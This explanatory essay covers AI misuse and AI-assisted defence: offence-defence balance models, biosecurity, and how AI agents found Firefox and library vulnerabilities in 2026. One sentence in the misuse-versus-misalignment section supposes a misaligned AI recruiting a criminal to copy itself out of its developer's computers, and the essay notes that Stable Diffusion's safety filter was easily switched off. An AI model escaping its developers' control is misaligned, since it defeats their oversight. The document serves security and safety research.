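# Using AI to defend against the misuse of AI, and choosing which research to do

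## What AI misuse is, and why AI might help against it

AI misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Criminals use AI to break into computers and run scams, people use it to make abusive images of others, and AI companies worry that someone will use it to develop a biological weapon. Defenders can use AI too. The kind of model that writes a fraudulent email can also recognise one, and a system that finds weak points in software can help the software's owner as well as an attacker.

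Misuse differs from other failures in being intentional. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) exclude accidents and incompetent use from their definition, so a hospital's reliance on a faulty diagnostic model would not be misuse. They also concede that "misuse" is a political word, since people disagree about what counts as harm, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

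Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define misuse more narrowly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, counting only what a user does against the intent of the system's developer. This definition works for a general chatbot, but it works badly for an app built to remove the clothes from people in photographs, since the app does what its developer wanted. The broader definition, which considers the user's purpose and the harm, fits abusive images better.

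Misuse differs from misalignment, in which the AI system itself acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. In a case of misuse, the system may work perfectly, but the user has asked it for something harmful. Correct instruction-following cannot prevent this kind of harm, so developers also have to control access and limit what the system will assist with (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques that do not are possible in principle. Misalignment and misuse can also occur together. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

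The public record of AI misuse is stronger for some kinds of misuse than others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scams that use cloned voices and fake video, in which company executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make and share pornographic images of classmates, mostly girls. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the report documents precautions rather than attacks. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

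The closest thing to a demonstration comes from chemistry, where two researchers redirected a drug-discovery program in 2021 to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, according to Anderljung and Hazell. The list was still far from a weapon, because someone would have to make a substance and spread it.

Nobody has good totals for AI misuse. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence on fake content comes from databases of individual incidents, and that many fraud victims are too embarrassed to report it. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Such figures are rare, and without them it is hard to tell whether a defence has reduced misuse.

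### From the model to the harm

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the capabilities they need, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Defenders can act at every stage. Spear phishing is a good example because it involves all three stages. The attacker sends a message tailored to one person, apparently from someone that person trusts, to get money, a password or a click on an infected attachment.

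An attacker can use a language model to write spear phishing messages. Good spear phishing used to take skilled labour, because someone had to choose a valuable target, research the target's contacts and write something plausible. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) noted that attackers therefore had to choose between sending many crude messages and a few good ones, and predicted that AI would ease that trade-off. Anderljung and Hazell report a small experiment from the same year in which a simple automated system sent tailored phishing tweets much faster than a human operator and drew a similar share of clicks. By 2023, a commercial model could write 750 words for $0.002.

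At this first point the defender is the company that runs the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can use a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, to label inputs and outputs as harmful or harmless. The company can also keep logs, suspend suspicious accounts, or open its most capable models only to users it has vetted. Harmful uses can be hard to tell from harmless ones. For example, a message that invites a stranger to click on a link may be phishing or ordinary marketing. All of these measures depend on the company staying in control of the model. It doesn't have that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run them on their own machine and alter them. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter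 with almost no effort.

The next stage is preparation, when the attacker needs things that a language model may not supply, such as an account that looks genuine and somewhere to send the money. To take over the victim's computer, the attacker also needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the people who install it. If defenders find the flaw first and patch it, the exploit won't work on patched computers, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

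For weapons, the best stage at which to intervene may be preparation. Anderljung and Hazell think measures outside AI probably matter more against toxic chemicals than any restriction on models. Companies that synthesise chemicals can screen their orders, and the export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention already focus on materials rather than information. In biology, firms that make DNA to order can screen their orders too.

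When the message arrives, a mail filter, which is another classifier, may stop it. Spam filtering is the oldest large-scale success of machine learning as a defence. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms had not invested in filtering. If the message gets through, the recipient may still be suspicious and leave the attachment unopened. If they open it, the exploit may fail because the computer is patched. If the computer is unpatched, intrusion-detection software may still detect what happens next.

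The last stage is recovery, which means stopping the loss, compensating the victim and finding the culprit. Logs that the AI company kept earlier can help investigators. Rules about who pays for the loss can also encourage prevention. In the United States, cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security before the next fraud. Institutions sometimes respond by fixing the weakness that the misuse exposed. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took them seriously until the student admitted it. The US government's portal for public comments now includes checks against automated submissions.

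Defenders work in a different order from attackers. They can find and patch software flaws before any particular attack exists, and they can monitor their networks without knowing who will attack or with what tools, so software is the natural place to start. Safeguards on the model come second because they depend on the cooperation of whoever runs it. Defences specific to one harm, such as screening DNA orders or filtering scam calls, come third.

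How much should society put into each link? Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later ones, because people there know more. A request for ways into a certain network could come from a burglar or from the network's own security staff, and the model's developer often cannot tell. Once somebody has used the answer, the difference is plain. They express the cost of a mistaken restriction as a product of ratios:

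(number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm ÷ average benefit) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (effect on misuses ÷ effect on uses)

Blocking what a detector flags is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than the value lost to false positives, which are harmless things the detector reports as problems. Detectors can fall far short of this. In 2023 OpenAI had a classifier for AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a misuse detector did equally well, one request in a hundred were malicious, each misuse did ten times as much harm as a legitimate use did good, and a block reduced the harm and the good by the same proportion. Blocking flagged requests would then prevent only about 0.3 times as much harm as the good it destroyed. Blocking can still be justified when the harm is enormous and later defences are weak,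 which is why Anderljung and Hazell support restrictions at the model for work on toxic chemicals.

### One tool, two users

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both protection and attack. For example, a program that examines software for flaws can help the owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Brundage and colleagues used this example in 2018 and concluded that AI is dual-use in the same way human intelligence is, and that researchers may therefore be unable to avoid producing work that could be used for harm.

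Attackers and defenders use the same tool for different jobs. An attacker needs one flaw and one machine that still has it, while a defender has to write a patch that works and install it on every machine. But the defender's work accumulates. Anderljung and Hazell note that a defender who keeps finding and removing flaws could eventually become invulnerable, if it is possible to write code without any. Whether it is possible is very uncertain, and much of the offence-defence balance (the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop the attack) depends on it.

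Brundage and colleagues also wrote a short story about such a tool, and it works well as analysis. In the story, AI-assisted flaw-finding first strengthens large corporations and parts of Western governments. A year or two later, organised criminals start using it for attacks. The defence mostly protects fully patched computers, but older phones and cheap household devices don't have it, and tens of millions of people pay ransoms.

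Some technologies favor defense more than others. Spam filters and vaccines, for example, are hard to use in an attack. Developers can also make a general model more protective, as OpenAI did when it removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2.

### Speeding up protection

It makes sense to want technologies that protect more than they threaten to arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named this idea differential technological development. He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, someone will violate a ban on it, and for the worst technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. So they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially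 those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying the development and spread of biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom treated advances as neutral for security if they help offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country made them. Much of AI falls into this category. He was also willing to include superintelligence among the things worth having early, despite its dangers, because it could help with so many other threats. The principle is therefore hard to apply to AI, which may be both the most useful protective tool and the thing we need protection from.

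The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues limited the question of misuse to AI that existed or was plausible within five years. It had 26 authors and grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Brundage and colleagues asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on. They also wanted AI researchers to borrow good practice from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and to bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

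Their research agenda was more specific. They wanted to adopt two practices from computer security: red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and confidential reporting of flaws in AI systems. They wanted research into alternatives to full openness, including assessing risks before publication and sharing some offensive security work only among trusted organisations. They called for education and standards that would build a culture of responsibility among researchers. They also asked whether institutions could distribute AI-based defences widely enough to shift the balance towards defenders.

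Brundage and colleagues called AI one of the best hopes against automated hacking, because the properties that make AI attacks cheap and repeatable also make AI defences cheap and repeatable. But they expected governments and big companies to get those defences first. Small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on protection that is built into common products or costs very little. They also thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from intrusion, which is a reason to be less optimistic about stopping scams than about securing software.

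In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned the principle into something closer to a movement. He was answering the "effective accelerationists", who want faster technological progress in nearly every field. His alternative, d/acc, stands for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He acknowledged that it drew on the older idea, and sorted protective technologies into four groups. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. Biological defence includes clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local producers can make. Cyber defence covers cases where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, and its tools include hardened operating systems and replacements for passwords. Information defence covers cases where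 they don't agree, and Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, which attaches corrections on Twitter when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly over power. Bostrom thought surveillance worth promoting because it makes regulation easier to enforce, and he was willing to consider pre-emptive force against a state that would not cooperate. Buterin distrusts any plan that gives a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that it will behave well. A company that reserves its strongest security model for vetted defenders, for example, follows Bostrom's advice about sequence but goes against Buterin's advice about decentralisation.

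Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones, but Buterin's first version, in 2023, offered little on slowing beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up, he said the most compelling objection he had received was that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all the defences, so someone has to slow the dangerous technologies too. He moved some way towards the critics. His first choice was legal liability, and if that proved too weak, he would back a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One of his liability proposals, which bears directly on misuse, would make the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI system hacked into it and used it to do catastrophic harm. This would give everyone who runs a vulnerable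 machine a reason to secure it. The research group Forethought, in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), still favours acceleration, which it considers easier and less adversarial than slowing.

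## Judging whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Speeding up protective technology only works if people can tell which technologies protect more than they threaten. For AI, that means judging the offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it for invasions as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio is better for the defender.

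Nobody can work out a single ratio like this for AI, or even for AI in computer security. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that a balance only exists for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) shows how much depends on the objective. Suppose AI made everything in computer security much cheaper. Defenders currently spend far more than attackers, so they would save more. But attackers could use their savings to attack more often, and those attacks might steal more data while shutting down fewer critical systems. Whether defence had gained would depend on which you cared about more, the data or the systems.

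### Attackers first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. If only the ratio of their spending mattered, the balance would stay the same, so if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million would beat $2 million. They think this is often wrong, and give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall.

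Their model of software has the same logic. An attacker and a defender search the same program for flaws, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, then on average:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

For simplicity, the model assumes that each side's finds are independent of the other's, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until there is nothing left to find.

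Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The average number of flaws the attacker can use is then 100 × p × (1 − p). At p = 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws on average, but the defender has found one of them, leaving 9 usable. At p = 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and can use 25. At p = 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has found 81 of them, again leaving 9. So as both sides get better at searching, the attacker gains until each side finds half the flaws, and after that the defender gains.

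The attacker has to do nine times as much work to get the 9 flaws at p = 0.9 as to get the 9 at p = 0.1, but still needs only one. For the average number the attacker holds to fall below one, each side has to find about 99 of the 100 flaws, and even then the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one. The defender's advantage may therefore come very late.

Better AI tools raise p for both sides, so the model suggests that AI flaw-finding will hurt defenders for a while and then help them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. At first the attacker gains an advantage by massing troops where the line is thin, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line.

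When both sides invest more, the defender eventually gains the advantage only if it can cover every possible attack, so this pattern probably won't hold everywhere. In missile defence, for example, interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship probably can't launch enough of them to stop every missile. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through on average, so 10 missiles produce one hit and 100 produce ten. More investment on both sides then helps the attacker at every level.

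### Late fixes, new code and unequal search

The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody has to write a patch and the victim has to install it. In the same illustration, if the victim has installed fixes for only half of the flaws the defender found, the attacker can use 100 × p × (1 − p/2) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the victim installs every fix | Usable flaws if the victim installs half the fixes |
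|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If half the fixes are missing, better searching for flaws favors the attacker no matter how good it gets. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to their assumptions, such as diminishing returns on effort, leave the basic pattern intact: better searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Slow patching undermines this pattern more, because the pattern requires attacks to fail wherever the defender has done everything possible. Installing fixes faster may therefore help defenders more than getting better at finding flaws.

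New code also adds flaws. If developers add 20 flaws a year and the defender's annual search removes nine-tenths of those present, the program settles at about 22 flaws before each search and 2 after it. If developers add flaws twice as fast, both numbers double. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a longer version of the same analysis, Lohn (2025) expects AI to leave defenders with more code and services to protect, though AI could also rewrite insecure code that no human has the time or interest to fix.

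One side may also find more flaws than the other. If the attacker finds half of 100 flaws and the defender finds a tenth, the attacker can use 45. If the rates are swapped, the attacker can use only 5. This difference is the argument for giving defenders a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that large US firms with early access to a flaw-finding model more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. The difference is also a reason to worry about organisations that lag in security, the subject of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025).

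The most contested assumption is that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to those defenders find. If both sides always found the same flaws, attackers would have nothing to use at any level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which would help defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite possibility. Because AI output is partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same software, and a defender could spend more on searching and still not fix the ones attackers find.

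Lohn imagines a defender's AI that finds and deals with a million weaknesses and methods of attack, and an attacker's weaker AI that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, some of the thousand may be missing from the million, which would give the attacker a way in. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker needs an equally strong AI.

Researchers could measure this by running several tools on the same code, and the same tool several times, and counting how many of the same flaws they find. But a large overlap could mean either that few flaws remain or that all the tools miss the same ones.

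### The case that attackers gain first

Guo and colleagues predict that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Nearly every defensive skill they list is also useful for attack, so both sides gain. They argue that attackers will gain more because of differences in how the two sides work.

An attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. Failed attempts usually do the attacker little harm, and the attacker can adjust the method or move to another target. A defender's errors are more serious, because a missed intrusion can undo the whole defence and a false positive interrupts legitimate work. Attackers can therefore start using an AI tool while it is still too unreliable for defenders. As an example of the harm a defender's mistake can do, Lohn cites a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines and disrupted businesses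 in many industries.

Defenders also have to test a patch before they deploy it, resolve conflicts with other software, install it everywhere and test again. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the published patch and attack machines that don't have it. If AI speeds up discovery but not installation, the right-hand column of the table is closer to reality than the middle one.

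When attacks become cheaper and more frequent, defenders with little money may give up some protections, which makes the next attack more profitable. AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them monitor and respond at scale, but *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, suggests that attackers may now benefit more, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run.

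As AI gets more reliable, defenders risk less by trusting it, so the point about errors gets weaker. The point about deployment still holds, because even a perfect patch protects nobody until someone installs it. The claim that an attacker needs only one success is also a little misleading. Lohn notes that an attacker often has to get past several defences in a row, that a mistake at any of them can expose the attack, and that a spy who wants to stay in a network may have to break in again after each discovery.

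Guo and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards defenders later, as AI writes and checks patches and developers design software to be secure from the start. They recommend giving defenders early access to new models so that this shift happens sooner. Mosk's result comes from firms that had such access, so it supports the recommendation more than it contradicts the forecast.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

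A defender usually has the source code, the human-readable version of a program. This matters for AI because a model's results on tests with source code do not reliably carry over to settings where an attacker can't see the code, according to Bengio and colleagues. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can read. A defender can also remove a flaw for good, which forces any attacker who relied on it to find another, and one defender's discovery can protect everybody who uses the same software.

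The strongest way to remove flaws from software is to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. No AI, however skilled, can find a flaw that the proof rules out. But such proofs have been rare because they take so much labour. Guo and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof took tens of years of expert work. Lohn recommends public funding for this kind of security because it protects against the worst case for defenders, in which AI becomes very good at discovering new flaws.

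Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that computer security favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then asked how AI would change each one. He reached no overall verdict, but his analysis of the individual arguments is useful.

Defenders gain most where they control the computing environment. They can run a powerful model on large servers and give it all the data it needs, while an attacker inside the network has to use a small model or send data out, either of which might set off an alarm. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes critical files. These delays remove much of the benefit attackers get from AI's speed. Small organisations could gain the most. Lohn thinks that if every organisation had expert-level AI, small ones might even become harder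 targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to attack.

AI helps attackers by letting them try more often. If one attack in a hundred succeeds and an organisation faces a hundred a year, it can expect one break-in a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to a thousand, the defender has to cut the success rate to one in a thousand to keep the expected number of break-ins the same. AI also gives unskilled people better tools, and it can remove clues to an attacker's identity, such as coding style and working hours. It could let states prepare attacks fast enough to use them in a crisis. Defenders can also weaken their own security by replacing staff and manual controls with AI systems that attackers can manipulate.

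Lohn concludes that AI will probably make computer systems more secure as long as defenders can keep up with the discovery of flaws. His most useful observation for researchers is that defenders mostly need to do simple tasks reliably, such as adjusting settings and reviewing alerts, while attackers depend more on novelty. AI developers win attention for new capabilities, so he wants funders and benchmark designers to reward reliability. He also wants funding for live patching, which updates a system without restarting it.

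He has since become more worried about layered defences, one of the defenders' advantages. In May 2025 he thought they looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, in *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that they could break down against attackers who adapt and operate at scale. An article in the national-security publication Lawfare is more optimistic about the largest targets. It predicts that automation will make the least difference where states attack large, well-funded organisations, because large organisations have more network data for defensive AI to analyse. Both could be right, since the balance between attackers and defenders is very different for a bank than for a small clinic.

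Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether AI helps defenders more than attackers in computer security. They can't tell whether AI has increased the overall scale of attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. They think the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards. For example, defenders in critical industries find it hard to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality, whereas attackers can use AI without such assurance.

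### Why biology is different

A software company can fix a flaw by sending the same change to every computer that runs the program, but nobody can patch the human body this way. The closest equivalent is a vaccine, which scientists have to develop for a particular pathogen and test on people. Manufacturers then have to make enough doses, and health workers have to give them. AI may speed up the design, but much of the remaining work is physical and slow, so defenders can know exactly which pathogen they face and still have no protection to offer.

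Looking for biological threats is riskier than looking for software flaws. When a researcher privately reports a software flaw, the software's owner can usually fix it, but if a researcher finds a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, defenders have no quick fix and attackers could copy the method. Laws and treaties also restrict such work. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, to test how much AI helps people, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about the real danger.

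Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. The later advantage they describe for defenders looks doubtful for these attacks, because nobody can prepare a separate countermeasure for every pathogen that someone might make. In this respect, biology is closer to missile defence than to software. But some protections work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of many diseases, and broad-spectrum antivirals would work against many viruses.

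Attacks are also harder in biology than in computing because they require equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. An attacker loses far more from a failed experiment than from a failed login, so the argument that attackers lose little by making errors is much weaker in biology. The difficulty of the physical steps gives defenders a reason to concentrate on them, for example by screening DNA orders.

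The evidence on how far AI lowers these barriers is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Studies of what people can do with AI's help have given less consistent results, and some experts think materials and laboratory work would still stop most novices. A survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Partly because safeguards are so limited, Bengio and colleagues consider AI for detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs a key part of the defence.

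### Questions to ask before starting work

The same questions can help a researcher judge very different threats, from software exploits to scam calls. The second, third and fourth questions follow from the conditions under which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain in the end.

1. Who is attacking whom, and what would count as success? A defence that keeps hospitals running may do nothing to protect patients' data.

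2. If the defender does everything right at one point, does the attack fail there? An exploit won't work on a computer with the right patch, but a well-trained employee may still believe a cloned voice.

3. Can the defender cover every point, and do so faster than new ones appear? If not, more investment on both sides may keep helping the attacker.

4. Is one gap enough for the attacker? If an attack has to pass several barriers, adding another barrier may be more useful than perfecting one.

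5. Do attackers and defenders find the same things when they use similar tools? For software, researchers can measure this directly.

6. Which step takes longest between discovering a danger and being safe from it? Speeding up any other step may achieve little, and faster discovery can even do harm if protection lags behind.

7. What could an attacker do with the results? A better flaw-finder helps both sides, so it matters who gets it first. A faster way to install patches mostly helps defenders, although Guo and colleagues warn that attackers could adapt an AI system that installs patches to install malicious software instead.

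## Finding software flaws before attackers do

For a long time, defenders had two main ways to search a program for flaws. They could pay an expert to read the code, which is slow, or use fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is cheap but depends heavily on luck. Language models can now combine the two by reading code, predicting where it might fail and running a test to check. In 2026 they found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

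### How the search works

Cloudflare runs network services for millions of websites, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the system it uses to find flaws in its own code. First, an agent (a model that can use tools and work through a task in steps) reads all the code for one project and writes a guide to how the program is built, where outside input enters and which parts trust which. Around fifty other agents then search at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one place. When an agent suspects a flaw, it writes and runs a short piece of code that should trigger the flaw. If nothing happens, the agent uses the result to revise its guess and tries again.

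A separate agent then re-reads the code and tries to disprove the finding. It has a different prompt and can't report flaws of its own. The system merges findings that have the same cause. For flaws in shared code, another agent checks whether input from outside can reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers this check the most important stage, since a flaw that no outsider can reach is of little use to an attacker. Finally, an agent writes the report.

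Cloudflare first pointed an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asked it to find flaws. In a repository of 100,000 lines, one agent could usefully cover perhaps a thousandth of what there was to examine before its working memory filled up. Using many agents with narrow questions worked much better.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, arrived at a similar design. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla had tried older models that only read the code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Running tests reduced the false alarms, because the system could discard any suspected bug it couldn't reproduce. The central instruction is still simple. It tells the model that there is a bug in a certain part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test.

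Telling a model that the code contains a bug invites false positives. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with words like "possibly". The test is therefore the main way to separate real flaws from imagined ones, and how well it works depends on the kind of flaw.

### Why crashes are easier to confirm than missing permission checks

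Many serious flaws are mistakes in handling memory. Languages such as C and C++ let programmers control memory directly, so a program may write past the end of the space it set aside, or use memory after giving it back. An attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the program. Developers can run the program with AddressSanitizer, which reports an error when the program touches memory it shouldn't. The same rule applies to every program, so this check can be automated without specifying what the program is meant to do.

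In one of the Firefox flaws that Mozilla published, the browser stored a number about a table's layout in a space that could hold values only up to 65,535, so a table with more rows than that could overflow it. Fuzzers had missed the flaw for years. The model proved that the flaw was real by writing a table that triggered it.

A missing permission check may not cause a crash. Suppose a clinic's website shows a patient's record to anyone who has logged in, when only the patient and the doctor should see it. The program fetches and displays the record correctly, but doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to see it. To confirm the flaw, a tester has to know who is allowed to see what, which differs between clinics and often hasn't been written down.

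Mozilla's list includes a related kind of flaw. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. The model found that a hijacked sandbox could send any wallpaper image to the more privileged part of the browser, which would decode it. This would do harm only if the image decoder also had a flaw. Finding the problem required working out how far one part of the browser should trust another, which Mozilla describes as difficult to automate.

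Some flaws that cause no crash are still easy to test. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a genuine bank website. Everyone agrees that a cryptography library must reject a forged certificate, so the test has a clear right answer. Automatic confirmation therefore needs a rule that the tester can state in advance, which is available for memory errors but usually not for permissions.

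### From Big Sleep to the AI Cyber Challenge

Google's Big Sleep project, a collaboration between its security researchers and Google DeepMind, announced its first real discovery in November 2024. Its AI agent had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. By August 2025, Big Sleep had reported 20 flaws in open-source software.

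That same month, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, and the systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. Because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted, they could count the ones that every team missed. This is an advantage over searches of ordinary software such as Firefox, where nobody knows how many flaws were missed.

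*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

### What the 2026 searches found

Mozilla tried Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 50 partner organisations before any wider release. Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

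In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff found 111, roughly two-thirds of them also with the AI system. AI therefore found about 345, or four-fifths of the total. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, in code that people and fuzzers had already examined many times.

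Mozilla rates a flaw high if the test produces certain kinds of memory error, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. It usually doesn't build an exploit to check this. A flaw rated high may not be enough on its own to take over Firefox, because attackers generally have to combine several flaws to get through the sandbox and the operating system's protections.

The model's failures support the view that defenders should remove whole families of flaws where they can. In earlier years, researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with shared templates that the privileged part of the browser relied on. Mozilla locked the templates by default instead of fixing each case. Its engineers later saw in their logs that the model had tried this route many times without success.

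Cloudflare used the same model on more than fifty of its repositories. Anthropic reports that the model found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered its false positive rate better than that of human testers. Neither company gave the rate. After a month, all the partners together had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released to approved defenders in November 2026, found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026). This was about half a year after Mozilla's earlier search found the 271. If the new flaws were already in the code in April, that search missed many that an attacker with a different model could have found. Developers may instead have added them since, in which case the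 81 would be a better measure of how quickly new code brings new flaws. Mozilla could find out by checking when each faulty line entered the code.

The same model showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model in the same set-up. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers evidence, repeatable tests and proposed fixes for the Firefox flaws. In a separate test on web applications whose source code it couldn't see, the model exploited flaws 40.3% of the time, so having the source code gives defenders only a partial advantage.

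AI can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that software relies on. Digg reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of cryptography.

Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of CVEs, the entries in the international public list of known software vulnerabilities, are not a reliable measure of security alone. Software makers don't have to file a CVE for a flaw they discover themselves, and they can group many flaws under one entry. Three CVEs for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Under this practice, those three entries would have become 316, although Firefox would have been no more or less secure.

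### How accurate the reports are

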